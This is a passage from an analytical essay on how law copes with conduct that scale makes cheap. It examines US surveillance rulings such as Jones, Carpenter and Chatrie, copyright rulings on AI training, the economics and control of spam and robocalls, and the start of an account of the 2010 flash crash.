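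The other objection, that people can call any overload a break, is more worrying in practice. A minister who would rather announce a new law than pay for inspectors has an obvious reason to make that claim. Opponents of new rules can also insist that a hopeless regime needs only a little more money. Schneier describes high-speed trading as fundamentally different from ordinary human trading. He may be right, but the description alone doesn't identify which rule stopped working or why. He was more cautious about AI in general, telling Big Think that whether it is qualitatively different from earlier information technologies depends a lot on the application.

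The tests help because the same evidence could point to either strain or a break. If an agency doubles its inspectors and violations fall to a tolerable level, the rule was under strain, not broken. The poor record of British fishing quotas, for example, may show only that the government spent too little on inspection. Anyone who calls it a break should estimate what adequate inspection would have cost and compare that with the value of protecting the fish.

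Automated enforcement makes the classification harder. Laprise (2025), in *The Perils of Legal Scale-Invariance*, argues that a lawyer's natural response to the flood of AI activity is to scale up the law by adding resources or automating procedures. She warns that this risks making the law less fair, because enforcement becomes more total and legal reasoning less grounded in facts. For example, a parking penalty that is reasonable when wardens catch few overstays may be harsh when cameras catch them all, and cameras can't exercise a warden's discretion. Replacing wardens with cameras therefore changes the instrument even if the wording of the parking rules stays the same, so if only cameras could make the one-hour limit work again, the old regime had broken.

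## How courts treat acts that scale has made cheap

For a long time, the practical barriers that Surden describes protected people from the police, who couldn't afford to follow everybody. When technology has removed such a barrier, judges in the United States have often decided whether the law should replace it.

### Practical obscurity

The phrase "practical obscurity" is best known from the US Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a case about criminal records. The FBI kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. A CBS reporter and a press group asked for the files on four members of the Medico family, whose company a state crime commission had linked to organised crime. The FBI released three of the files after the men had died, but refused to release anything on the fourth, Charles Medico.

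The Supreme Court rejected the press's argument that Medico had almost no privacy left to protect because arrests and convictions are public events that anyone could look up. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country and a summary on one computer. It reasoned that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the information if it had been freely available elsewhere. The Justices also noted that 47 states restricted access to such summaries, even though the individual events in them were public. The collection was more revealing than the separate records, which is an example of what McKenna and Hartzog call "scale is different."

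The Court also made the rule categorical. Justice Department guidance on information requests quotes the Court as saying that the interest in keeping rap sheets obscure "will always be high". Officials therefore don't have to weigh each request separately, which matters when there are 24 million files.

But the decision protected less than its language suggests. The Court was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies release, and it treated whether the Constitution protects privacy as a separate question. The exemption wouldn't stop a company from collecting the same arrest records from the same courthouses and selling them. It also took ten years to settle whether the FBI could withhold one man's file. The requesters sued in 1979, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the group that lost.

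### The price of following someone

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant from a judge to search for evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't limit police conduct that doesn't count as a "search". In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that officers who used a beeper, a simple radio transmitter, to follow a car hadn't conducted a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. The defendant warned that the police could then watch any citizen around the clock. The Court answered that different principles might apply if such dragnets ever became possible.

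By 2012 the police could track a car remotely for weeks. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a case in which officers had attached a GPS device to Antoine Jones's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine Justices called this a search, but for different reasons. Five of them, led by Justice Antonin Scalia, relied on the physical act of attaching the device, so the length of the tracking made no difference. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and three others, thought the length mattered. Before computers, he argued, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because few investigations could justify the cost of a long pursuit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but agreed with Alito about long tracking, so five Justices supported his view as well.

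*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates the hourly cost of several methods of tracking a person, which Alito did not do. Some of these hourly costs fall as the tracking goes on, because they include one-off charges that are spread over more hours.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost of 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
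| One car following a beeper | $105 to $113 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 to $10 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $0.04 to $5.21 | $30 to $2,800 |

The covert pursuit needs five agents at $50 an hour and five cars at $5 an hour, for a total of $275 an hour. Over 28 days (672 hours), that comes to $184,800. For the GPS device, two agents spend an hour fitting it and an hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service costs $40 a month, for a total of $240. The pursuit therefore costs 770 times as much. These figures leave out equipment and the time officers spend studying the results, but neither could plausibly close a gap of that size.

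The beeper saved much less because two agents still had to sit in a car day and night. Bankston and Soltani use this difference to explain why the Court treated beepers and GPS differently. They propose, as a rule of thumb, that a new technique invades privacy and the Fourth Amendment should apply if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. Beeper tracking doesn't meet that threshold, since a five-car pursuit costs only about 2.6 times as much. GPS tracking easily does, since using a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much.

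They admit that the threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule also gives odd results for short periods. Following someone with five cars for two hours would cost $550. At the 2009 prices they cite, Sprint charged $30 a month to locate a phone, so two hours of tracking would be 18 times cheaper than using the cars. AT&T charged $100 to begin and $25 a day, so tracking would be only 4.4 times cheaper. Under the rule, the police would need a warrant to track a Sprint customer for two hours but not an AT&T customer.

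### Restoring the balance

Bankston and Soltani tried to quantify a theory from the law professor Orin Kerr. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), Kerr argued that judges try to keep the balance of power between police and criminals roughly constant, tightening limits on the police when technology gives them new powers and loosening those limits when it helps criminals. On this view, a warrant requirement restores some of the effort that technology removed, because an officer who could get someone's location with a click must first write an application and persuade a judge.

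*Riley v. California* (2014) fits the theory well. Police may search an arrested person's handbag without a warrant, and the government argued that a phone was no different. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that this was like treating a ride on horseback as no different from a flight to the moon. The Court required a warrant because, as it later recalled in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a phone holds "vast quantities of personal information". The suspect was carrying the phone just as they might carry a handbag, but the amount of information on it changed which rule applied.

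Four years later, the Supreme Court decided *Carpenter v. United States*. Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over records of which masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records showed his location about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business, such as cheques given to a bank. The Court refused to extend the doctrine to these records, which it called "qualitatively different". People carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and the company keeps records on everyone, so the police needn't choose a suspect in advance.

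The phone records were cheaper than a pursuit, and they also allowed the police to trace someone's past movements, which no number of cars could do. Comparing hourly costs misses that second difference.

The obvious objection is that courts can't say how much tracking is too much. In *Jones*, Alito was sure that four weeks was too long but wouldn't say how long would have been acceptable. *Carpenter* held that obtaining seven days of records was a search and left shorter periods undecided. Kerr criticized the *Jones* opinions even though they seemed to follow his theory. Bankston and Soltani report his objection that hardly anyone knows how common surveillance is, so people's guesses about what the police are likely to do are a poor basis for a constitutional rule. A cost test avoids relying on those guesses, but it still needs a cutoff.

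### Everyone near the bank

The Supreme Court has since ruled on much shorter tracking, in a case where the police began without a suspect. In May 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Security cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone, but the investigation stalled. The police then obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data on every phone inside a boundary at a given time. They drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union and sent the warrant to Google. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's location about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

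Google first supplied an hour of data on 19 people, without names. The police initially wanted more data on all 19, and according to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion, they narrowed the list only because Google insisted. They picked nine people, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the circle. Finally, the police asked for three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

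Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Lower-court judges disagreed about whether the Fourth Amendment applied at all. In Chatrie's case, the full appeals court split seven to seven.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the police had conducted a search. The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life, so the police should be able to obtain short periods freely. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five Justices, asked where such an exemption would end, and whether an officer under a six-hour limit could obtain six hours, skip half an hour and then obtain six more. She declined to set any limit, noting that a brief wiretap is still a search and that the police had recorded only 18 minutes in the Court's leading wiretap case.

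At least for phone location, this removes the objection about how much is too much, because the test is how much data the police could have taken, regardless of how much they took. Google's database covered everyone's movements, so letting the police choose exactly the two hours they wanted made the database more useful to them and hardly less intrusive.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer could have tailed him for the same time without a warrant. He would have asked instead whether the data belonged to Chatrie, who could edit or delete it, much as a car still belongs to the driver who gives the keys to a valet. Kagan's opinion contains a partial answer, which is that an officer has to decide whom to tail before the robbery, and one officer can't tail 19 people.

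Alito, who had written about the tiny constable, dissented. He thought two hours was clearly too short to count, and that the majority had abandoned the limits of *Carpenter*. He also asked why phone location should have more protection than bank records, which can show that someone has seen a psychiatrist or given money to a political party. That question is the hardest for the majority to answer. Bank records are also detailed, stored for years and easy to search, and few people can manage without a card. If scale is the reason for protecting location, it is hard to see why a lifetime of spending records should still follow a rule the Court made for paper cheques in 1976.

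The ruling doesn't ban geofence warrants. The Supreme Court left the appeals court to decide whether this one was specific enough and had adequate grounds. The ruling may not help Chatrie, because the trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional but still admitted the evidence, holding that the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. In July 2025, Google began keeping Location History on users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Google was the only company known to have answered them, so this change had largely ended the practice eleven months before the Court ruled.

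### Schoolchildren and language models

Judges in copyright cases face a similar question about companies that copy books to train AI. In the United States, the fair use exception allows some copying without permission, depending on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied this test to AI training within two days of each other and disagreed sharply about the market effect.

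In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It had bought and scanned printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup held that training the models and scanning the purchased books were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The authors feared that the models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. He reasoned that copyright exists to encourage original writing, not to shield authors from competition.

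Alsup reasoned as Ohlhausen did with her "guy named Bob". He imagined people in place of the machine, found that they would be doing nothing wrong, and concluded that the machine's effect on the market was acceptable too.

In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching children to write. He said that teaching children is nothing like creating a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He called the resulting harm market dilution. A model could cause it without reproducing a sentence from any book, by helping people produce so many similar books that the originals sold less. He expected the effect to vary between writers, since Agatha Christie's books would probably keep selling while the next Agatha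 Christie might never be noticed.

Suppose publishers release 1,000 romance novels a month and readers buy a million copies, an average of 1,000 copies per novel. If people use AI to add 9,000 more novels a month, and readers buy the same number of copies but choose at random, the publishers' novels will sell an average of only 100 copies each. Alsup would consider this competition, which copyright law permits, while Chhabria would treat it as harm that could decide the case.

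Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta. He rejected the authors' two main arguments, that Llama could repeat short passages from their books and that they had lost the chance to sell training licences. They had offered almost no evidence of market dilution. He warned that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, but his ruling applied only to the thirteen authors who had sued.

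Their failure may reflect the difficulty of proving this kind of harm as well as poor preparation. An author has to show that AI-written books reduced sales, which also depend on fashion, reviews and luck. The author also has to show that the copying made a difference, since a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might flood the same market. Alsup's view is much easier to apply, but the fourth factor concerns the effect on the market. Comparing a model with a classroom seems the wrong way to judge that effect if the two would affect the market very differently.

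The US Copyright Office had come closer to Chhabria's view a month earlier. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), it acknowledged that this was uncharted territory but warned that the speed and scale at which AI generates content posed a serious risk of diluting markets for the kinds of work in the training data. It also doubted the comparison with human learning, because people remember what they read imperfectly, whereas training uses perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed. Courts may find the report persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

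The case law was still unsettled in late 2026. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million titles, and the settlement received final approval in July. Scale affected the total only by multiplying the price per title. On 29 September a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for copying Westlaw's summaries of legal cases to train a rival search tool. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the dispute between Alsup and Chhabria remained open.

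### One case at a time

Part of premise 3 of the argument for existing law is that a change in amount doesn't change which rule applies. The privacy decisions contradict this. The Justices treated a compiled record differently from scattered ones, a phone differently from a handbag, and a database of everyone's movements differently from a car tracked by a beeper. In copyright, the point is disputed, and Alsup's ruling is good evidence that a judge can still find the amount irrelevant.

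A defender of existing law could fairly reply that no legislature had to act. The Justices reached these results by interpreting an amendment from 1791 and a statute from 1966, much as Chisholm expects courts to do. This supports the modest version of the argument, that governments should try existing law first. It doesn't answer the objection to premise 3, since the judges adapted the old rules because the amount had changed.

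The courts were also slow to respond. The ruling in *Chatrie* came ten years after Google's first geofence warrant, and by then the police had used thousands of these warrants. Courts also depend on someone bringing a case. Chatrie could challenge the search because prosecutors had charged him and had to explain how they found him. The other 18 people whose data Google handed over had no charges to fight, and may never have learned that the police had looked at it.

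## Spam and the limits of suing senders

A lawsuit also requires someone to sue, and people who receive spam, or unsolicited bulk email, rarely know who sent it. For years, the United States tried to control spam through complaints and lawsuits against senders. This approach can work when a nuisance has a few traceable sources, but spammers hid their identities and paid almost nothing for each extra message.

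### What 350 million emails earned

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured the sales from a live spam campaign without sending any spam themselves. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet, which is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's operators sent instructions to most of these computers through other infected machines, so the researchers infected eight of their own to relay instructions. As instructions passed through, the researchers' software changed the links in the spam to lead to a copy of the advertised pharmacy site. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but the checkout page returned an error, so nobody could pay. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

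| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emails assigned for sending | 347,590,389 | |
| Emails accepted by a mail server | About 82,700,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The 28 baskets, all but one for male-enhancement products, totaled $2,731.88. There was one sale for every 12.4 million emails, and each million emails brought in less than $8.

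A business could not operate by post at that rate. Kanich and colleagues cite estimates of $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters, so mailing 347.6 million would have cost at least $86.9 million. Spam delivery services charged a little under $80 per million emails, or less than $28,000 for the whole campaign.

Advertising of either kind is worth sending when

conversion rate × profit per sale > cost per message

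If each sale brings the sender $50, a mailing that costs 25 cents per letter breaks even with one buyer in 200, while email at $80 per million needs only one in 625,000. The pharmacy campaign fell far short of that rate, so anyone who had hired a delivery service at the going price would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, in which case another million emails would have cost them very little. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of the botnet's activity and that the whole campaign took in around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying their conversion rate, which was based on only 28 sales, to other campaigns.

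Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised collected about $200 million a year worldwide. Even if courts had confiscated all of that revenue, it would have covered only about 1 percent of American losses. Most recipients lost only a few seconds at a time, which is too little to sue over.

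### From trespass to the CAN-SPAM Act

Email providers had more reason to sue, because they paid for the machines that handled the spam. In CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions (1997), the online service CompuServe won a court order against a bulk emailer. The judge relied on trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's movable property. Cyber Promotions had kept sending mail after CompuServe told it to stop, and the mail used up CompuServe's disk space and processing power.

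The California Supreme Court limited this approach in Intel v. Hamidi in 2003. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The court held, four to three, that this was not a trespass because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. It distinguished the spam cases, in which providers complained that the quantity of mail had burdened their systems. So the amount of email helped determine whether the rule applied. A provider swamped by a thousand small spammers might therefore struggle to prove that any one of them had impaired its machines.

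Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003. The Act allowed unsolicited commercial email but banned false routing information and misleading subject lines. Senders also had to give a postal address and a working way to opt out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state officials and internet providers could sue, but ordinary recipients could not. Honest businesses could easily follow these rules, but criminals who sent spam through thousands of hijacked computers had no reason to include a postal address.

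### A list of people who don't want spam

Congress also asked the FTC to plan a do-not-email registry, modelled on the popular do-not-call registry for telemarketing. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against it, mainly because spammers would use it to find people to email.

Telemarketers can find working phone numbers by dialling in sequence, but there are far too many possible email addresses for that to work well. A do-not-email registry would have solved this problem for spammers, and the FTC called the result a "National Do Spam Registry". Even if the FTC kept the list secret and only offered to remove registered addresses from marketers' mailing lists, a spammer could submit a million guesses and get 900,000 back. The missing 100,000 would be real addresses that the spammer could then email.

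Companies that wanted to build the registry suggested technical safeguards. One was to store only hashes, scrambled versions of the addresses that nobody can practically unscramble. But a spammer who has guessed an address can scramble it the same way and check whether the result is on the list. Another was to plant secret addresses in the registry, so that any mail sent to them would expose a leak. But a spammer who only tested guesses would never come across them, and if someone stole the whole list, they would expose the theft only after it had happened.

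The FTC also doubted that it could punish anyone who ignored the registry. Phone companies bill the caller, so they keep a record of where a call came from. Email was designed without a way to verify the sender, and only the recipient's address had to be accurate. Britain had already tried a stricter rule that required marketers to get consent before emailing people. Spam made up 54.9% of email there when the rule took effect in December 2003 and 60.1% four months later. The trial was short, but it gave the FTC little reason to expect more from a registry.

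### Finding the sender

By June 2004 the FTC had brought 62 cases in which spam was an important part of a deceptive or unfair scheme. Few of those cases were mainly disputes over whether the conduct was illegal. As a Virginia prosecutor told the FTC, "finding the person is the trick". Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spammers were sending more than 120 billion messages a day by 2008.

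The experience of one large provider, which the FTC described without naming it, shows how hard it was to identify and sue spammers. In 2003 the provider collected 45 million spam messages in decoy accounts and linked 2.6 million of them to somebody. It identified 271 people or firms but had enough evidence to sue or warn only 91. That took about 12,100 hours, or 133 for each of the 91, before any litigation. A lawsuit could then cost from $100,000 or less to more than $2 million. Four big providers announced six lawsuits under the new Act against 225 defendants but could name only nine of them.

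By the usual test for telling strain from a break, enforcement against senders had broken, and more than a shortage of lawyers was to blame. At an assumed $200 an hour, finding those 91 spammers cost about $2.4 million, which is tiny compared with the annual harm that Rao and Reiley estimated. But the provider had traced only about 6% of the spam in its decoy accounts. Spammers routed much of the rest through badly secured servers or infected home computers, often without the owners' knowledge. More investigators would have found more of these computers without necessarily getting closer to the spammers.

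Anonymity was part of the reason the law failed to stop spam, and an anonymous letter can be just as hard to trace. But letter writers have to buy stamps, which keeps the problem small enough for the police to ignore most of it. Email costs almost nothing to send, so senders who were hard to trace could send billions of messages a day.

### Filters and sender authentication

Some providers told the FTC that suing spammers was expensive and often fruitless, and that they spent most of their anti-spam money on filters instead. Providers can filter spam without knowing who sent it. One common kind of filter compares the words in a message with those in spam that customers have reported. Providers also use reputation lists, which record the computers that have recently sent spam.

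Kanich and colleagues checked Storm's computers against a widely used reputation list. Of the computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any spam to send, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. By contrast, the provider's legal team had needed 133 hours of work to identify one spammer. Gmail let about seven in every 100,000 of the pharmacy emails into the inboxes of the researchers' test accounts, and Hotmail let in none, but many smaller email systems seemed to have no effective protection.

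Filters also discourage spammers from sending mail indiscriminately. According to the FTC, spammers pay for lists of valid addresses, even though writing to a million random ones is practically free, because a computer that sends lots of undeliverable mail attracts attention. Providers may then block everything from it, including messages that would have led to sales. Spammers adapted by hijacking more computers, varying the wording of each message and sending even more mail. The filters therefore need constant work, but the people maintaining them can respond much faster than a court.

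Filters work better when the sender's name is genuine. After rejecting the registry, the FTC promoted sender authentication, including at a summit in November 2004. Three standards now do most of this work:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a company's web address, publish a list of servers that may send its email.
- DKIM adds a digital signature, so the receiving server can check that the signing domain vouched for the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.
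- DMARC lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine mail that uses its name but fails these checks.

Email authentication methods make it harder for a sender to exploit someone else's good reputation. They cannot establish that the sender is honest, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate mail from it.

Large email providers have since made authentication a condition of delivery. In 2024 Gmail began requiring it from senders of 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. These senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail and keep user spam reports below 0.3% of messages. The CAN-SPAM Act had required a way to opt out twenty years earlier, but Gmail can enforce its rule by refusing a sender's mail.

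### The banks behind the pills

Spammers could replace a blocked computer or web address within minutes, but the shops they advertised still had to take payment. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) found that payment was a chokepoint, a point where a large number of acts must pass through a few intermediaries.

Most of the spammers worked on commission, typically 40% of each pharmaceutical sale. The shop's operators handled the website, the pills and the card payments. To take cards, they needed a bank willing to accept a high-risk business, and few were. McCoy and colleagues had earlier found that just three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in more than 95% of the spam they studied. A bank that dropped a shop might keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had held back to cover refunds and fines, and finding another bank could take weeks.

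Investigators could find a shop's bank by placing an order and tracing the payment. They could then complain to Visa or Mastercard, whose contracts ban merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. The bank faced rising fines unless it contested the complaint or acted on it (Krebs on Security, 2012). Shops generally stopped using a reported account within a month. McCoy and colleagues found that a focused campaign by brand owners had greatly reduced card sales of counterfeit software. A less careful campaign against pharmacies had weaker effects, though some closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

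These results were not a cure for spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) pointed out that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and that much spam didn't directly sell anything. According to McCoy (2016), the payment companies that served counterfeiters also adapted, building systems to screen out investigators' test purchases and sharing blacklists of suspicious buyers.

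A chokepoint also helps only if the company that controls it wants to act. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* reports that Visa and Mastercard almost never cut off banks that handle fraudulent transactions, although they can. A Visa executive testified that the company didn't think it worthwhile to ban individual scammers, because they could get around the ban.

### Robocalls

In 2004 the FTC thought automated phone calls were easier to control than spam, because the phone system left a billing record and only the most sophisticated telemarketers could fake their number without a phone company's help. Internet calling weakened both safeguards. It made calls very cheap and false numbers easy to display, so phone calls developed some of the same problems as email.

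Congress responded in 2019 with a law requiring phone companies to authenticate callers. Under the system they adopted, STIR/SHAKEN, the company that originates a call attaches a digital signature showing how confident it is that the caller has the right to use the number. Large carriers had to introduce it on their internet-based networks by mid-2021. Americans still received billions of robocalls a month in 2025, although that count includes wanted calls such as appointment reminders.

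Older parts of the phone network can't carry the signature, so it may be lost before the call arrives. A careless or dishonest carrier can also vouch for callers it knows nothing about. But authentication helped more with email mainly because providers could combine it with much more information. A mail server can scan a whole message before deciding where to put it, while a phone company has to decide how to handle a call before anyone has spoken.

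### Control without a court

The prohibitions on deceptive spam remained sound as written, but mail providers and payment companies took over most of the enforcement that the law had given to officials and plaintiffs. The premise that a rule works equally well when the amount of conduct it covers changes was therefore false for spam.

Defenders of existing law can reply, with good reason, that the private systems depended on it. The card networks could fine banks over counterfeit pills because selling them was illegal. McCoy and colleagues report that a White House official responsible for intellectual property took part in the talks that made it easier to complain about these merchants. The CAN-SPAM Act expressly left providers free to refuse mail. Congress also didn't have to design a filter, and if it had written one into law in 2003, spammers would have found a way around it long before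 Congress could change it.

The outcome was also tolerable, since email remained useful and people with a good filter see only a small fraction of the spam sent to them. This supports the modest version of the argument for existing law but not the strong one, because filters and sender authentication are a different kind of tool from lawsuits.

The new instruments can harm people who have done nothing wrong. If a provider handles ten billion legitimate emails a day and its filter misplaces one in 10,000, it misplaces a million a day. A job applicant whose email lands in a spam folder may never find out. A sender whose mail Gmail blocks has to ask Gmail itself to reverse the decision, whereas a London driver can take a parking ticket to a tribunal. The FTC noted that providers had to disconnect customers whose infected machines were sending spam, even if the customers knew nothing about it.

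These decisions also rest with very few companies. Seven providers already controlled more than half of American consumer email accounts in 2004. A small charity has to follow the largest providers' rules for bulk mail but has no say in them. The same concentration makes filtering and payment bans effective, so it would be hard to remove these companies' power without losing some protection against spam.

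### Spam and fraud written by AI

AI makes persuasive text cheap, but bulk spammers never spent much on text. Storm's software already filled in templates so each message looked different. A better-written pill advertisement might get past a filter that checks only wording, but it would still come from a computer on a reputation list and lead to a shop that needed a bank to process its payments.

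Fraud that depends on conversation is more worrying. Someone who poses as a relative or a new romantic partner has to answer the victim's questions, sometimes for weeks, which limits how many people one criminal can deceive. A language model can write the replies, and voice cloning can imitate a familiar voice on the phone. If such a scam takes $1,000 from one target in 100,000, the criminal could spend one cent per target, or $10,000 per million, and still break even. That is about 125 times the old price of sending spam, and it would pay for a good deal of AI-written text.

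The protections that worked against pill spam would be less effective against these scams. A scammer who approaches a few hundred carefully chosen people doesn't send enough mail to stand out, and one who asks for a bank transfer or cryptocurrency doesn't need a merchant account with Visa. The extra law enforcement that the White House wants will help if investigators can trace the money or the caller. Otherwise, they will have the same trouble finding scammers as the provider that spent 12,100 hours looking for spammers.

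## High-frequency trading and the flash crash

Mail providers can let some spam through because one unwanted message does little harm and they can improve the filter the next day. Stock exchanges have much less time to correct a failure. By 2010 computers handled most American share trading. On 6 May that year, prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes, too quickly for any official to intervene. Regulators had rules for halting a falling market, but they had written them after a crash that lasted two days.

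### How an electronic market works

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose the highest offer to buy is for 500 shares at $10.00 each, and the lowest offer to sell is at $10.02. Traders call the two-cent gap the spread. Someone who wants to sell 1,200 shares immediately gets $10.00 for the first 500 and less for the rest, perhaps $9.98 for the next 400 and $9.90 for the last 300. Depth is the number of shares that standing offers would buy or sell near the current price. In a market with little depth, even a modest sale can move the price a long way.

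Market makers supply much of the depth. They offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and they earn the spread if they do both before the price moves. They lose money if the price falls before they sell, so they avoid holding much stock. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers place and cancel orders in tiny fractions of a second. They make huge numbers of trades and rarely hold anything for long. Many act as market makers, often with no duty to keep buying when prices fall.

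The 2010 crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, which tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each contract was then worth about $55,000. When the E-mini becomes cheap relative to the shares in the index, traders called arbitrageurs buy the contract and sell the shares, so a fall in futures prices reaches the stock market almost at once.

### The halts in force in 2010

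The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their staffs described the older safeguards in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by almost 23%. The next day, exchanges halted trading in many shares, options and futures without coordinating with one another. A presidential task force concluded that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". From October 1988, all the markets would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400.

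Those thresholds were originally equivalent to falls of about 12% and 20%, but they shrank in percentage terms as share prices rose. Regulators raised them to 350 and 550 points, but on 27 October 1997 a fall of only about 7% still closed the market early. The first halt began at 2:36 p.m. and lasted half an hour. Prices then fell rapidly to the second threshold, which ended trading for the day. Regulators decided that this fall hadn't justified an early close, so in 1998 they raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. They also decided that a 10% fall at or after 2:30 p.m. would no longer stop trading, so that the market could close normally.

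Individual exchanges had their own pauses. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share whose price was moving too fast, but other exchanges kept trading it. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, paused it for five seconds when automatic sell orders were about to push the price down too far. Until January 2008, it had also limited daytime falls to 5%. Otherwise, the system relied on review afterwards. Exchanges could cancel trades at obviously wrong prices, and regulators could investigate anyone they suspected of manipulation.

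### Twenty minutes on 6 May

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), published on 30 September. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt before the crash. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow had fallen about 2.5%, and standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

| Eastern time, p.m. | What happened |
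|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%, and arbitrageurs carry the fall into shares |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrink to $58 million |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's software pauses the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
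| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers disappear for some individual shares, which trade at absurd prices |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at ordinary prices |

The fund group was protecting shares it already owned against a further fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's E-mini trading volume, whatever the price, so it would try to sell 2,700 contracts after a minute in which 30,000 were traded and 9,000 after a minute in which 100,000 were. On an earlier occasion, the group had used human traders as well as programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

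High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, but once they held about 3,300 they began to sell. With few other buyers, they traded rapidly with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The fund's program used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster as volume rose.

Most of the trouble in individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their computers to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could decide whether to continue. The staff had to consider whether the prices were data errors. They also worried that exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a deal, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms withdrew. Others returned to trading by hand, but could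 follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Market makers on the stock exchanges had a duty to quote prices for both buying and selling at all times. Some met it with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000, which they never expected anyone to accept. When the real offers disappeared, only stub quotes were left. Small investors suffered because many had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a share falls to a certain price. Someone with a $40 share might have set the trigger at $36, expecting to get about that much, and received a cent. The quoting duty applied to these market makers, but it didn't help investors when they needed it.

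### Why the market-wide halt never came

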